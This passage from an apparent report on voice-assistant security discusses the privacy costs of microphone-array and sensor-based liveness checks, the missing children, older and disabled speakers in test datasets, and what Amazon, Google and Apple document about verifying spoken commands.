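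### What the checks reveal about a household

Sending every microphone channel to a server reveals more than sending a single cleaned-up voice recording. Anyone who obtains the separate channels can redo the beamforming in another direction. They could estimate where the user was standing, or bring out a background conversation that the device's software had suppressed.

Sending only the features protects privacy better than sending recordings, but it does not make users anonymous. ArrayID's features identify speakers so well that a company storing them could probably tell which member of a household gave each command. LiveArray keeps both recordings and features at home. Its designers wanted to protect users from eavesdropping on the connection and assumed that the server was secure. They did not test whether the changes sent to the server reveal anything about users' voices.

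VAuth adds an accelerometer that records whenever it is triggered, and the user has to wear it and keep it charged. A lip check needs a camera that sees people's faces in a kitchen or bedroom, and it stops working when someone covers the lens. A log of sonar or radar readings would show when people are at home and how they move around, though not their faces or words.

Some households already have sensors that a check could use. Amazon's 2025 Echo Show displays, for example, use a 13-megapixel camera to recognise people who walk up to them. A security check that used the same images and discarded them immediately would add little to what the device already collects. Adding a camera is a harder choice for someone who bought a speaker without one to avoid being filmed.

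### Whose voices the tests left out

The speakers recorded for ArrayID, EarArray and ReMASC included no children and nobody older than 36, although both groups also use voice assistants at home.

The LiveArray study found slightly higher accuracy for women, at 97.7 to 99.6 percent, than for men, at 96.6 to 97.8 percent. It included only two women, which is too few to support the team's conclusion that performance is stable across genders.

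The gaps matter most for checks that learn what a live voice sounds like. A detector trained on young men may mistake a child's higher voice, or the quieter speech of someone with Parkinson's disease, for a machine. Even among the young adults in ArrayID's quiet test room, accuracy was very poor for one person whose voice was not in the training data. Enrolling users would probably help, but reading out 51 commands is tiring for someone who finds speech difficult, and impossible for someone who speaks through a synthesiser.

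Checks that compare two recordings of the same moment depend less on the user having a typical voice, but they exclude people for other reasons. Someone with sensitive skin may not tolerate a necklace or earbud, and a lip check would reject commands from a person who wears a face veil. A manufacturer that made any of these checks compulsory would need another way to confirm commands, such as a button on the device or a message on a phone.

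### What manufacturers say they do

Manufacturers document features that check who is speaking or whether the speaker knows a secret. Google lists Voice Match, its speaker recognition feature, for the Home Speaker, and Apple offers voice recognition on the HomePod. For years, Alexa has let owners set a spoken four-digit code for purchases.

A spoken code works well against an attacker who has never heard it, whether the command arrives by loudspeaker, ultrasound or laser, but poorly against replay. The owner has to say the code aloud, so a recording of a complete purchase includes it. Voice recognition can accept such a recording too.

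Amazon also described in 2019 how Alexa avoids waking up when a television advertisement mentions its name. Devices compare the sound with stored fingerprints of known advertisements, and Amazon's servers check whether the same audio is arriving from many homes at once. This works well against broadcasts, which sound much the same in every home, but a new recording that an attacker plays in one home would match neither the fingerprints nor audio from other homes.

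None of these measures needs an array or a second sensor. In attackers' experiments, one smart speaker responded to a laser only when the light reached most of its microphones, and some cars accepted certain commands only from the front seats. These are the closest known examples of products using an array to restrict commands, but neither behavior is necessarily a security feature.

Amazon's newest devices have much of the hardware for a second check. Its Omnisense platform combines audio with ultrasound, Wi-Fi radar and an accelerometer, and on the Echo Show it also uses the camera. According to a June 2026 Amazon press release, the screenless Echo Dot Max and Echo Studio include all of these except the camera. Amazon presents the platform as a convenience. In its examples, Alexa starts a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, or warns that the garage door is unlocked after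 10 p.m.

Amazon's announcements don't mention using these sensors to detect replayed or injected commands, and Google's specifications list only touch controls as sensors. These documents contain no evidence that a deployed assistant uses its microphone array or a second sensor to decide whether a command is genuine. This is only weak evidence that no such check exists, because product pages seldom describe security in detail and a company may prefer not to tell attackers what it looks for.

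The Omnisense hardware could probably support at least a simple presence check. If the radar and ultrasound detect nobody at home, the speaker could refuse to unlock a door or place an order, which would stop a hacked television from giving those commands in an empty house. Users would not have to enrol, wear anything or wave at the device. The check would offer no protection while someone is in the room, and it would have to make an exception for people who call home and give a command over a loudspeaker.
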